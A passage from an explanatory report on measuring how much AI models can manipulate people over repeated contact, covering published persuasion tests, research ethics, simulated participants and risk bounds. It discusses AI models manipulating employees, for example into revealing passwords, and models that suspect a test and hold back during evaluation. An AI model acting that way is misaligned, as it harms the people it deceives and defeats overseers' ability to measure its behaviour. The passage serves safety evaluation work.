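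xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much simpler test, a game called MakeMeSay. The model has up to 15 turns to get another AI, Grok 3 Mini, to say a secret codeword that the model itself may not use. It won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4. The model also loses if its opponent guesses the codeword, so the game has a built-in form of discovery. But the card gives only the share of wins, and without knowing how many of the losses were discoveries, one can't calculate d. xAI calls the game a particularly simple benchmark and infers from the poor result that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

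That inference is weak because skill at one kind of manipulation doesn't seem to carry over reliably to others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared leading models in several environments and found that their ranking in one task did not transfer to the next. A model that rarely wins a word game could still be good at getting an engineer to approve something.

| Test | Who the target is | Contact before the test | What it measures |
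|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Akbulut and colleagues) | Crowd workers | None | Beliefs and small acts straight after one conversation |
| Anthropic | Simulated social media users | None before a simulated campaign of several weeks | How well the model runs the campaign |
| xAI | Another AI model | None | A codeword within 15 turns |
| Proposal by Dassanayake and colleagues | People like the company's employees | Not specified | One suspicious act during a work task |
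| Exposure experiment | Ideally the same | 0, 1, 5 or 20 conversations | The same act, by exposure and delay |

None of the three published tests can measure the multiplier, because no participant in them encounters the same AI more than once. The tests can still show which models deserve closer study.

Even a well-designed test measures only how a model behaves during the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 and its sister version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model holds back in a test, the measured p is too low, and recruiting more participants doesn't correct the error.

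### How far researchers may go

Realistic tests of manipulation are hard to reconcile with informed consent. Dassanayake and colleagues note that people are less susceptible when they know they are in a manipulation study, so participants should at least not know about the side task. These researchers also require approval from an ethics board. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in an experiment, so they used invented charities, investment funds and food supplements. A test at work could similarly use a password that opens nothing, as long as the participant believes it is real.

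Long exposure makes the problem worse. In a single-session study, researchers can explain the deception within the hour. Akbulut and colleagues did so with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood. Over four weeks, participants may act on false beliefs or grow attached to the AI before researchers tell them about the deception. Telling them every week what the AI had been doing would protect them, but it would undo the accumulation the experiment is meant to measure.

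Kirk and colleagues found a workable balance for a less harmful subject. Participants could press a button at any time to end a conversation and report harm, but they used it only for technical problems. They received educational material every week and a full explanation at the end, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. However, none of them had been deliberately deceived for four weeks, so an ethics board might well ask for more safeguards. The board could limit the false claims to technical details of an invented project, and require researchers to check a month later that no participant still believed those claims.

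Employees need extra protection because they may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks them to take part, and they could fear for their jobs if they fail the test. An outside team could run the test and give the company only group results. The groups that have purely helpful conversations raise fewer concerns, since the AI deceives them only at the end. An ethics board that rejected weeks of manipulation might still approve those groups, and their results alone would show how much ordinary trust raises the hazard.

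### Simulated employees

Language models could play the employees instead. This would harm no one, and a developer could run millions of conversations. But the designer decides how much a simulated employee remembers by choosing how much of the earlier conversations to give the model, from full transcripts to nothing. A simulation can therefore show the consequences of an assumed retention rate, much as the formula does, but it can't measure the rate in people.

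Simulated targets may also change what the manipulating model does. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy conversations and found manipulative cues more often in them than in the real ones, under both sets of instructions. They think this is because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. A simulated test could therefore misjudge both how often an AI uses manipulative methods and how often those methods work.

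Simulations are still useful for finding faults in a test before people take part, and for choosing which tasks to study. A developer who wants to rely on them for more than this could first run the same experiment with people and with simulated users at 0, 1 and 5 earlier conversations. If the simulations predicted the human results in advance, their prediction for 20 earlier conversations would deserve some weight, though their prediction for 5,000 would deserve much less.

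### What single-session data can support

A safety case with only single-session data can give an upper limit on the success rate at first contact, for the tested model, tasks and kind of person. It can also give an upper limit on the total risk of a deployment in which each employee faces at most one attempt. If p is below 0.1% and the AI makes one attempt on each of 100 employees, the risk that at least one succeeds is below 10%, whether or not the outcomes are independent. This assumes that the employees resemble the participants and don't already trust the AI more than the participants did.

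For repeated attempts, the safety case needs an explicit assumption about later conversations. Let K be the largest factor by which the success rate of any later attempt, averaged over everything that may have happened before, exceeds the first-contact rate. Then the union bound gives

chance of at least one success ≤ n × K × p

With p below 0.1%, 20 attempts and a K of 5, the limit is 10%. With 100 attempts and a K of 10, it is 100%, which rules nothing out. The 99% confidence from the test applies only to p. Single-session data contain no information about K, so the developer has to justify the choice of K separately and should report the limit for several values. Setting K to 1 assumes that months of contact never make an employee easier to manipulate.

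Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. If a new model is no more persuasive at first contact than one the company already uses, that is some evidence that it won't be much worse in later conversations. But the rankings in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* changed from task to task, and a new model might remember more or be more useful, which could earn it more trust. The comparison therefore needs several tasks that resemble the company's own work.

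Single-session data are more decisive when the result is bad. If 2% of newcomers hand over a password in their first conversation, the developer can conclude, without knowing how risk accumulates over repeated attempts, that the model can manipulate staff, because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from the first attempt.
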